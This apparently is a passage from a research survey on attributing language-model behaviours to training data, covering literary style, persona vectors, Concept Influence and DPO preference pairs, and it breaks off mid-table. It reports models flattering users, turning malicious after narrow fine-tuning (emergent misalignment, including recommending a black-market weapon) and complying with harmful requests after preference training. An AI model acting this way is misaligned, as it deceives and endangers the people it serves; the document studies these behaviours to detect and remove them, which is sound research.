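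The ranking of the methods also differs between studies. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced both TrackStar and the original tail-patch test. That version of the test takes a separate training step on each of the top ten passages and averages the signed changes, so decreases offset increases. For facts traced in a model with 8 billion parameters, TrackStar scored 2.11%, BM25 0.83% and Gecko 0.54%, the reverse of the order on the Gutenberg model. Gradient comparisons may suit facts better than style, or the different scoring rule may matter, but neither set of results shows which explanation is right.

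### Retraining without the top passages

The better evidence for DABGO comes from actual retraining. For each of four generated samples, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest, at most 0.6% of the training set, and trained a new model with the same settings. The loss on the generated text was consistently higher after they removed DABGO's top passages than after they removed those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This test measures counterfactual influence directly and shows its direction, since models trained without DABGO's top passages assigned a lower probability to the original model's output.

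Four samples is a small number, given how much two training runs can differ by chance. The passages also overlap. Both halves of each passage appear in its neighbours, so removing that passage alone leaves all its words in the training set. This probably makes the measured effects too small for every method, and it favours any method that ranks neighbouring passages together. We also can't tell from a higher loss on the whole text whether the model lost support for the author's voice or for the events described.

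### A battlefield passage by Edward P. Roe

Berdoz and colleagues print only one literary example in full. Its prompt comes from *His Sombre Rivals*, a novel by Edward P. Roe with scenes from the American Civil War. In the prompt, the narrator reaches Centerville and finds everything in confusion. The model continued in the first person with soldiers, a flank and a march, but its prose is barely coherent, with clauses such as "the enemy had given me a roar of fare".

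DABGO's top passage comes from the same novel, *His Sombre Rivals*. The narrator sees troops emerging from the woods, takes them for reinforcements, then recognises the flag and comes under fire. Gecko's top passage is also a first-person battle scene from the novel. BM25 and TrackStar did plainly worse. BM25 chose a scene from a romance in which women are "vaporizing" and men smoking, and TrackStar chose a page on imagination from a manual of public speaking. Because DABGO and Gecko both found the right author, book and subject, the example cannot show whether style played any part.

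There are small signs that it did. The generated text contains "As it was, I was quite sure", and DABGO's passage has "As it was, I was cut twice". The generated "I could not help feeling that" has a close match in Gecko's passage. Neither phrase has anything to do with war. But both were ordinary nineteenth-century English, and two matches in one example could easily be chance.

DABGO can also score single tokens by comparing their probabilities under the two copies. In the Roe passage, the highlighted tokens include several instances of "I" along with "flag", "fires" and "bullets". The pronoun reflects how the story is narrated, while the other three words describe the battle. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish that any highlighted token plays a causal role. One could test the pronoun's role by rewriting the novel's battle scenes in the third person, retraining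 the model and counting how often it still writes "I".

The incoherence of the output limits what the experiment can show about more complex aspects of style. A model that can't write a coherent sentence may have learned pronouns, stock phrases and period vocabulary, but it can hardly have learned irony or pacing. A ranking of its sources therefore can't show where irony or pacing comes from.

### Separating style from topic

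Topic can badly mislead a classifier meant to detect style. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell two English translations of the Bible apart. When the training data took different verses from each translation, the classifier was right 94.9% of the time on test data arranged the same way, but only 55.3% of the time on test data where both translations covered the same verses, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had mostly learned which verses went with which label. A classifier trained on the same verses from both translations scored between about 86% and 89% on every test. A collection of novels resembles the training data with different verses, because each voice comes with its own subject matter.

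For facts, *DataDignity* (2026) guards against this with decoy documents on the same topic that lack the facts needed for the answer. For Roe's style, a decoy would be another novelist's account of a Civil War battle, or a paraphrase of Roe's battle scene that removes the style.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, varied the training data itself by training a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch on each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain. Each model received 643,041 tokens and trained until its loss reached the same level. The researchers held back one book per author, measured how well each model predicted it, and repeated the procedure ten times with different random choices. The model trained on an author's other books always predicted that author's held-back book best. Since the models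 differed by design only in their training text, that text must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than a ranking, though it concerns an author's whole output and not single passages.

To find out which features of the text were responsible, the researchers trained new models on three altered versions of the books. The first kept the content words but replaced all function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", with a placeholder. The second kept the function words and replaced the content words. The third replaced every word with its part of speech. The content-word models reliably identified their own author in six cases out of eight, the function-word models in five, and the part-of-speech models in three. Both kinds of words help identify an author, but either kind alone does so less well than the full text. The Melville model easily identified his writing from complete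 sentences but not from any of the three altered versions, so what makes his writing recognisable seems to be how his words combine.

The function-word result is the best evidence here that a model can learn something about an author apart from subject matter. It isn't conclusive, because function words include pronouns, which depend on who a story is about and who tells it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites a study by Mikros and Argiri in which many features that were expected to be topic-neutral correlated with topic.

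Two of the eight authors come close to a natural experiment. L. Frank Baum created the Oz series and Ruth Plumly Thompson continued it, so their books share a setting and many characters. Comparing the models' losses still distinguished the two authors. The Thompson model had the lower loss on the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under Baum's name but which scholars now credit to Thompson. Each model also did better than the other on a non-Oz book by its own author. Thompson's function words identified her reliably, but her content words did not reach the study's threshold, as one would expect of a writer using someone else's setting. Baum's content words did identify him, so the two authors' subjects still differed somewhat.

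In a second experiment with much shorter samples, Hicke and Mimno (2025, *Looking for the Inner Music*) fine-tuned language models to identify which of 27 novelists had written a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. They withheld one novel by each author from training, because a model might otherwise recognise a book by its characters. On the withheld novels, the two largest models named the right author roughly a quarter of the time, about 6.5 times the rate expected by chance. Their accuracy was clearly higher on unseen sentences from novels they had partly trained on, so some of what looked like an author's style was specific to one book.

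Some of the models' correct answers could have come from pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3 named the author of 33% of the excerpts, and of 88% of those by Dickens. Google's Flan-T5 XL named almost none, so its later success is better evidence that it learned about style during fine-tuning.

Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences from the withheld novels. Masking names of people and places lowered accuracy by only about 4% for Flan-T5 XL and 9% for Llama 3. Shuffling the word order lowered it far more, and Flan-T5 XL did worse than a simple classifier that ignores word order. Masking function words also lowered accuracy, but masking the same number of random words lowered it slightly more for Flan-T5 XL and considerably more for Llama 3. Removing capitals and punctuation made authors a little harder to identify but had almost no effect on identifying genres, such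 as horror or mystery.

These models had trained on normal sentences, so part of each drop may have occurred because the altered text was unfamiliar. Stropkay and colleagues avoided that problem by training new models on each version. Still, in both experiments an author's signature was spread over common words, rare words and their order, so methods that look for a few telling features are poorly suited to finding it. Pronouns again link style to subject. When Hicke and Mimno examined which input tokens Flan-T5 XL attended to, "her" and "she" most distinguished women authors from men, perhaps because women wrote more about women.

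Separating style from topic remains difficult even with larger collections. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which models the styles of 40,000 authors, states that there is no perfect way to remove topic. Its results were worse on online communities absent from its training data.

Current models can recognise authors without fine-tuning. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 who had written 15,000 anonymous reviews of machine-learning papers from 2020, none of which had been public. It named the right person for 55%, with no list of candidates and no web access. Exposure to an author's work seems to matter a great deal. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, correctly attributed 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and none of 91 by unknown authors. This fits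 the idea that a model pretrained on someone's writing retains usable information about their style. But a reviewer's specialism also helps identify them, and a model that can recognise a writer's style may not write in that style itself.

Baum's and Thompson's books would make a good test for DABGO. A researcher could train one model on both sets of books, prompt it with a sentence from one of Baum's Oz stories and rank the training passages. Baum's books set outside Oz would rank above Thompson's Oz books if the ranking followed style, and below them if it followed topic. Retraining the model without each group in turn would show which one its phrasing depends on.

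## Character traits traced with directions in a model's activations

The studies of the shutdown plea and the Gutenberg books each started with one piece of output and ranked training texts by their influence on it. This method suits questions about a particular passage better than questions about a character trait, because even a very flattering reply consists mostly of content other than flattery.

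### Why a single reply leads back to its own words

A reply might open with "What a wonderful question!" and then explain for three paragraphs how to feed a sourdough starter. Its log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so its gradient is also a sum, and most of the terms come from tokens about flour, water and jars. A training text about baking makes those tokens more probable, while a gushing letter to a film star does so for perhaps the first five tokens of the reply. The influence formula adds up all these contributions and doesn't separate the opening from the rest, even when only the opening is of interest.

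In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries, once by influence, estimated with EK-FAC, and once by shared wording, scored with BM25. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common. This is well above the 0.1% expected from unrelated rankings, but most of the influential documents were not among the closest word matches. A cruder influence estimate that omits the Hessian had only 1% in common with BM25. If EK-FAC is the more accurate of the two estimates, as is usually assumed, then shared words do contribute to influence, and a better approximation won't remove documents with matching words from the list.

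Shared format also affects how similar gradients are. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put the questions of five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true-or-false or a choice from A to D, and compared the gradients of the resulting fine-tuning examples. Different benchmarks with the same type of format had a cosine similarity near 0.4 after a correction for noise, while the same benchmark in two different types of format had a similarity near zero. The comparison used raw gradients, without a Hessian, and quiz answers are very different from prose. Still, such a method might find little similarity between two equally gushing replies if one is a bulleted list and the other a paragraph.

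Yu and colleagues added decoy documents to their training set of made-up facts. The decoys copied the format of the test question but described an irrelevant function. TRAK then recovered almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC recovered fewer than before. This was partly because standard methods average over a whole document, which dilutes the signal from the few tokens that state the fact. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token, so a token the model has learned well hardly counts. Yu and colleagues dropped that factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens per document. With these changes, a simple gradient comparison recovered 100% of the right documents in one setting, up from 1%.

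That repair suits facts, which a few tokens can state, but I am much less sure that ten tokens can convey warmth. Word matching also works better for facts, because they contain names to search for. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used BM25 as a baseline, and Kowal and colleagues cite it as evidence that simple word matching can match or outperform influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

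One remedy is to apply the ordinary influence formula to many replies at once. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies to each of 44 questions and had another language model rate how harmful they were. They then weighted each reply's gradient by its rating minus the average for that question. The ten weights sum to zero, so if every reply to a question about mending a roof mentions a ladder, the gradients for "ladder" roughly cancel. What remains is mostly the contrast between harmful and harmless replies.

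### How to build a persona vector

Another remedy is to describe the trait in terms of the model's activations. As a model reads or writes, each layer computes an activation, a vector of numbers, for every token. In 2025 Chen and colleagues showed how to find a direction among these vectors that corresponds to a character trait, which they called a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the procedure starts from an ordinary description of the trait and doesn't need a labelled collection of texts.

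Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, both follow the recipe closely:

1. Write opposing instructions, in five phrasings each. For flattery, Wu and Henriksson's instruction is to agree with users' opinions and "tell them what they want to hear", even at the expense of accuracy. The opposite instruction asks for candour.
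2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a second model, the judge, score every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard those that score below 50 on either.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each remaining answer, average again over each group of answers, and subtract:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{trait}} - \bar a_{\text{opposite}}.$$

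Both groups of replies answer the same questions in the same language, so subtraction mostly cancels shared topics such as sourdough, which single-reply attribution can't do. To check the result, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations while it writes. If its replies become more flattering, the direction influences the trait and isn't just correlated with it.

The same method can be used for traits that aren't vices. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a list of 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic", and *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) uses labelled text to build similar vectors for tones such as joy. These directions can also appear early in training. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints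 still steered the finished assistant. Humour was the exception among their four traits, as its vector had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining. The persistence of the other vectors helps with attribution because a direction measured before fine-tuning is likely to represent much the same trait afterwards.

Chen and colleagues used this to screen training data before fine-tuning. The model to be fine-tuned first writes its own answer to each prompt in the dataset. A program then measures how far the activations extend along $v$ for the dataset's response and for the model's answer. If they extend much further for the dataset's response, training on it will probably push the model towards the trait, so a developer can remove that example.

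### Concept Influence and its simplifications

The screening method compares activations and never asks how the parameters would change. Concept Influence, which Kowal and colleagues introduced in February 2026, puts the trait direction into the influence function itself. The behaviour $\phi$ is no longer the probability of a reply. It is the extent of the activation $a(x)$ along the direction, $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, for some test text $x$. The influence of a training example $z$ is then

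$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

(The paper omits the minus sign. With it, a positive score means that the example strengthens the trait.) The formula still requires a test text, and Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's replies that their judge had rated highest for the trait. The wording of those replies can therefore still affect the scores, though less directly.

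In one example from Kowal and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. To see which kinds of training text influenced this reply, they grouped the data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. The ordinary influence function gave its highest scores to groups on legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence gave its highest scores to groups on slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

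Concept Influence takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function. Four simplifications turn it into a method about 20 times as fast. The matrix $J_x$ records how each entry of the activation changes with each parameter when the model processes $x$, and $J_z$ records the same for $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the trait is $J_x^\top v$, and the relevant part of the training gradient is $J_z^\top \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z)$.

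The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix:

$$-\,v^\top J_x J_z^\top \, \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z).$$

This discards curvature, so the formula now treats every parameter as equally easy to move.

The second also replaces $J_x J_z^\top$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v^\top \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z)$. The product $J_x J_z^\top$ described how a parameter change caused by the training example would carry over to the test text. Without it, the expression no longer depends on the test text and contains no information about how training on one subject alters behaviour on another.

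The third removes the remaining gradient. The vector $-\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training response more probable. Kowal and colleagues substitute the difference between two activations, one for the training response $y$ to a prompt $p$ and one for the model's own answer $y'$:

$$v^\top \big[a(p,y) - a(p,y')\big].$$

This is the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues used for screening. The substitution is a plausible approximation, but it isn't strictly derived. Because it discards the loss, it doesn't measure how strongly training on the example would push the model.

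The last step drops the model's own answer, which leaves $v^\top a(p,y)$, the vector filter. The model no longer has to write an answer to every prompt, which saves most of the remaining time. But without this baseline, the score measures how much of the trait a response contains, not how much it would add to the model.

Suppose the direction for flattery is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Training response A lavishly praises a poem that a user shared, while the model's own answer would have been more restrained. Response A has the activation $(2, 1)$, and the model's own answer has $(1, 1)$. Training response B is a toast for a retiring colleague and has the activation $(3, 1)$. The model would have written exactly the same toast.

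| | Vector filter | Model's own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$ | $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$ | $0.6$ |
| Response B | $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$ | $2.6$ | $0$ |

The filter ranks B above A, although B teaches the model nothing new. A developer who removed the top-ranked example would lose a harmless toast and keep the response that teaches flattery. This happens because the two prompts call for different amounts of praise. If the model's own answers all had the same projection, subtracting it would leave the order unchanged, so the filter would work as well as the slower method.

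### Emergent misalignment as a test bed

To check these rankings, researchers need a trait that fine-tuning reliably produces. Betley and colleagues found one in 2025, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. This is a demanding test for attribution because the training data and the behaviour may have no words in common.

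Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They ranked the examples by their influence on one of two traits, "evil" or sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree), removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and trained again. A judge scored the new models' replies for the trait from 0 to 100.

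Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score. Conversely, models trained on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of the data could be much more "evil" than models trained on all of it. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a selected subset produced a score roughly ten times as high.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence performed best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, Concept Influence and the projection difference both beat ordinary influence functions on all four, and the projection difference came first on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the projection difference did well because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than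 the methods that use a trait direction, and the vector filter did well. Llama showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, so that combination could not be used to compare the methods.

On the flawed maths, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference did better, but was less reliable than the methods that use gradients. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The correct total is 72, but the flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets 144. Nothing in this mistake is malicious, so the activations probably contain little that a direction for "evil" could detect. If training on bad arithmetic makes a model malicious, the connection lies in how the parameters change, which the second simplification ignores.

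The half-benign design also makes the task easier, because a method can score well by telling good examples from bad ones, which an ordinary content filter can do. Paulo and colleagues removed this shortcut by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of career advice, all of them bad. About 45% of the model's replies to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the data hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The content filter WildGuard, used in the same way, had much smaller effects, but when half of the advice was good, it changed the misalignment rate as much as EK-FAC did. Results on half-benign data are therefore weaker evidence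 that a method measures influence itself.

The rankings also depended on the model. For bad career and educational advice, the correlation between two different models' influence scores was sometimes negative, whereas two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Olmo's own scores were generally more useful for filtering its data than scores from other models. Paulo and colleagues could not determine what made an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to rank higher, but choosing examples by those qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence.

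Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on ordinary data, using OpenAssistant Conversations, a set of dialogues written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% is toxic. Before fine-tuning, the base model Qwen2-7B had an evil score of about 0.5 and scored 38 on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation and instruction following. Training on all of the English dialogues raised the MTBench score to 67 and the evil score to about 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest also raised the MTBench score to 67, but the evil score to only 0.8.

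This result is attractive for anyone preparing training data, though both evil scores are very low on a scale that runs to 100. Some of the improvement may come from using less data, since the evil score rose as the researchers added more. The result shows that the method that needs the least compute of the four can be good enough when harmful examples look harmful, but it is weaker evidence of which dialogues caused the trait.

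### Tone and literary voice

These attribution experiments did not study an author's voice. Of the traits they did study, sycophancy is the closest to style, and "evil" is mostly a matter of content. The approach can extend to voice only if a model has usable directions for literary qualities.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, looked for such directions in order to make a model imitate particular writers. They had a language model rewrite samples of a writer's text so that one aspect changed and the rest stayed the same. Then they asked GPT-4.1 which aspect had changed most:

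| Aspect meant to change | Rewrites in which it changed most |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% |
| Tone | 93.5% |
| Syntax | 87.0% |
| Perspective | 63.5% |
| Figurative language | 50.5% |
| Structure | 25.5% |

Computing a persona vector requires two sets of texts that differ in one respect. A model can write sets that differ only in tone, but it mostly can't write sets that differ only in structure, because reorganising an argument tends to change the wording and tone too. Tracing a sarcastic or tender tone to training data therefore looks feasible, while tracing how a writer builds a scene looks much harder.

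Capturing an author's voice also seems to require more than one direction. Tran and colleagues merged the directions for four aspects of style and tested them on Reddit posts. Compared with a single direction for the whole style, this raised an automatic measure of style match from 0.552 to 0.676 in a Llama model, but only from 0.655 to 0.678 in a Qwen model. The aspect directions shared a large component, but once it was removed, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. A single "Jane Austen direction" would average over these conflicts and lose some of what makes the prose hers. Someone tracing her influence might do better to rank the training data separately for each aspect, though the rankings may disagree.

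Long texts pose a further problem because the recipe averages activations over all the tokens of a response. An average can reflect a sombre tone that lasts throughout a story, but it is poorly suited to detecting that a story stays cheerful until its last line. This matters less for flattery, which is usually spread over a reply, than for literary effect, much of which depends on where things come in the text.

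### When the direction captures something else

A direction contains every consistent difference between the two groups of sample texts, intended or not. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a pair of prompts for formality, one for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The answers will differ in formality, but also in medium, addressee and probably length. An attribution based on a direction from such pairs might return business emails rather than formal writing in general.

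A variation on the flattery example shows how a faulty direction can distort the ranking. Suppose someone built $(0.6, 0.8)$ to represent warmth, but the warm samples were also longer, so the first number tracks warmth and the second tracks length. A response that is warmer than the model's own answer but no longer, with a difference of $(1, 0)$, scores 0.6. A response that is longer but no warmer, with a difference of $(0, 1)$, scores 0.8. The longer response ranks first, so a developer who deletes the top-ranked responses will get a terser model that is about as warm as before.

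Steering with a persona vector can change more than a model's tone. Wu and Henriksson steered three models with persona vectors while the models answered school exam questions. In the smallest model, the humour vector lowered the average mark by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering towards seriousness lowered it too. Across the three models, some of the steered answers contained invented evidence or contradictions. These results don't prove that the vectors are wrong, because strong steering can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the trait.

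Choosing directions from the variation in a model's own activations does not solve the problem. In *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), Mallavarapu and Gu sampled 30 answers to a prompt, found the two directions along which the activations varied most, and had a language model name them. For a Qwen model, 72.8% of these directions matched a stylistic control people had said they wanted for that prompt. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% did, because its main directions mostly reflected the structure of the answers.

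Retraining will expose some of these mistakes. If the developer removes the top-ranked examples and the replies get shorter but no colder, the direction was measuring length. This check works only if warmth in the retrained model is measured independently of the direction. In the persona-vector experiments, language-model judges both filter the samples that define the direction and score the retrained model. For "evil" that may do little harm, since malice is fairly easy to recognise. But a judge that scores short sentences as emotional restraint would approve the wrong samples, and then rate the model as less restrained after the training texts with short sentences were removed.

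## Formatting, wordiness and flattery traced to preference data

Researchers have to name a trait before they can build a persona vector for it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, searched without naming a trait in advance for habits that a model had acquired in preference training, and then traced one of them to particular preference pairs. They studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose developers have published the preference data and the model's parameters from before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

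### Comparing a change in behaviour with a preference pair

Take a prompt $p$ that OLMo 2 answered with $r_0$ before DPO and with $r_1$ afterwards. The behaviour-change vector is the difference between the average activations for the two replies:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0).$$

Xiao and Aranguri run both replies through the earlier model, so the vector reflects a difference between two texts and not between two networks. For a preference pair $d$ with prompt $p_d$, preferred response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, the datapoint vector is

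$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-).$$

This resembles the projection difference used with persona vectors, except that the rejected response replaces the model's own answer. It suits DPO, because the gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is also a difference:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w \,\big[\nabla \log \pi(r_d^+ \mid p_d) - \nabla \log \pi(r_d^- \mid p_d)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a response, $\beta$ is a constant, and $w$ shrinks towards zero as the model learns to favour the preferred response. Whatever the two responses share mostly cancels, so the model learns little from a pair except how its responses differ.

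The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for bold type and one for length, and a reply's activations changed by $(3, 1)$. A pair with the vector $(6, 2)$ scores 1, and a pair with $(1, 3)$, which mainly favours length, scores 0.6. A pair with $(0.06, 0.02)$ also scores 1, since the cosine does not depend on the size of a vector. A pair can therefore rank at the top even if its two responses barely differ.

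### Habits that nobody had named

To find unknown habits, Xiao and Aranguri took a sample of real user prompts and a random sample of preference pairs, and calculated the cosine for every combination. They put the scores in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. A clustering algorithm then reordered the rows and columns so that similar ones were next to each other. A block of high scores means that one group of pairs favours the change that occurred in replies to one group of prompts. A person has to read the texts and work out what they have in common, because the algorithm doesn't name the change. The same main clusters appeared when the researchers repeated this with eight other samples.

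Two of the clusters were stylistic. In one, the model had learned to put section titles in bold, and in the other, to give long replies to short greetings. Direct counts confirmed both habits. Across 500 prompts, the average number of bold markers per reply rose from about 1.1 before DPO to 6.1 after, and the average reply to a greeting grew from about 20 tokens to 34.

The matching preference pairs look like plausible sources of the increases. In one, a user asks whether the model speaks Spanish. Both responses say yes and offer help, but the preferred one repeats the offer in several ways. In another, the prompt asks for a "minimalist tone", but the preferred response has a bold title and bold headings. The counts show that DPO caused the increases, but not that these particular pairs were responsible.

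Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes follow-up work at Aranguri's company that predicts which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress. The predictions are based on features that are more common in preferred responses. *Where do LLM values come from* notes that these features correlate with actual changes in the model's behaviour.

### The retraining test

Because each retraining test required a complete new DPO run, Xiao and Aranguri tested only one habit, which was compliance with harmful requests rather than a matter of style. After DPO, the model complied with some requests of this kind that it had refused before. The researchers averaged the behaviour-change vectors for 150 such prompts and ranked all 378,341 preference pairs against the average. In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Removing the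 top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful replies from 7.63% to 2.86%, and swapping their labels instead cut it to 1.66%.

They compared this ranking with three others. One was random, and another came from a language model that rated how harmful each response was. The third came from LESS, a gradient method that Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. LESS trains a small set of added parameters on a sample of the data, here 5% of the pairs, then calculates each pair's gradient with respect to those parameters only. It adjusts the gradients for the way the optimiser scales its steps, compresses each to 8,192 numbers, and scores a pair by how closely its gradient matches those of the 150 examples. It doesn't use a Hessian. The rates of harmful replies after retraining, in per cent, were:

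| Change to the data | Random | LESS | Activation vectors | Language-model rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs removed | 6.78 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 3.48 |
| 12,000 pairs removed | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| 30,000 pairs removed | 6.67 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 3.61 |
| 3,000 pairs swapped | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| 12,000 pairs swapped | 5.16 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 4.63 |
| 30,000 pairs swapped | 4.96 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 3.73 |

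LESS did better than the activation vectors when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs and much worse when they removed 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy for pairs that have little to do with the behaviour. That would explain why removing more pairs stopped helping, but not why the rate rose from 3.10% to 5.78%. Some of the rise may be chance, because the published margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and random removal gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%.

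Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, from 7.63% to 4.96%, probably because reversing 8% of the labels weakens much of what DPO teaches. The 1.66% should therefore be compared with 4.96%, which makes the effect smaller than it first appears. Swapping 30,000 pairs also lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 72.5% to between 68% and 70%, whichever ranking the researchers used, while removing pairs did not lower this score.

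Xiao and Aranguri did not run this test on the bold titles or the long greetings, so the only evidence linking those habits to particular pairs is the similarity of the vectors. They considered harmful compliance harder to attribute because it has no obvious surface marker. Bold markers can be counted, though a habit that is easy to find in the data isn't necessarily easy to remove.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar test on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data of an OLMo model. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data, chosen by a range of attribution methods, had little effect on the model's tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. The model may have learned to comfort people from many texts that don't contain those words, or may have had the habit before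 SFT. Bold formatting was also hard to remove, and for most behaviours no method did better than random removal. The exception was refusal, which is close to the behaviour that Xiao and Aranguri changed, so their success is weak evidence that the same method would remove a habit of style.

### Habits inherited from other models

The responses in OLMo 2's preference data came from 20 other language models. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded several responses. The highest-graded response became the preferred one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri found that InternLM-2.5-20B had written 455 of the preferred responses in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. Those 455 were 1.87% of all the model's preferred responses, whereas the 3,000 pairs were 0.79% of the whole dataset.

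They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four most over-represented models, two InternLM and two Gemma models, and retrained. The rate of harmful replies fell to 2.33%, somewhat lower than after removing 30,000 individual pairs. When they ranked pairs by scoring each against the closest of the 150 vectors instead of their average, they got a slightly different set of four models, and removing those models' pairs lowered the rate to 1.17%.

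These results don't single out the two InternLM and two Gemma models as the source. The four had written 99,004 of the preferred responses, more than a quarter of the total, and the researchers also removed pairs in which one of the four had written only the rejected response. They did not try removing four models at random for comparison. The language-model rating selected four entirely different models, and removing those also lowered the rate, to 3.03%. The maths score barely changed in the InternLM and Gemma test, however, so that removal did not simply undo DPO.

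A model could inherit Gemma's formatting in the same way, but only if that formatting is more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. For example, DPO encourages bold type if responses with six bold markers are usually preferred to responses with one, but it has almost no effect on bold type if all 20 models use six. GPT-4o's grades determine which responses are preferred, so its preferences may matter as much as the styles of the models that wrote the responses. One could separate the two effects by having a different judge grade the same responses and then training again.

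### The stage at which flattery appears

Preference training is the usual explanation for sycophancy, on the theory that people reward models for agreeing with them. Two studies from autumn 2026 found only limited support for this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) attributes sycophancy mainly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found larger or more consistent effects from automated judging and from information about the user.

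Yang and colleagues measured three small open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. The Perez benchmark measures how often it sides with an opinion that the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT covers requests for advice and combines emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance and acceptance of the user's premise. The scores, in per cent, were:

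| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
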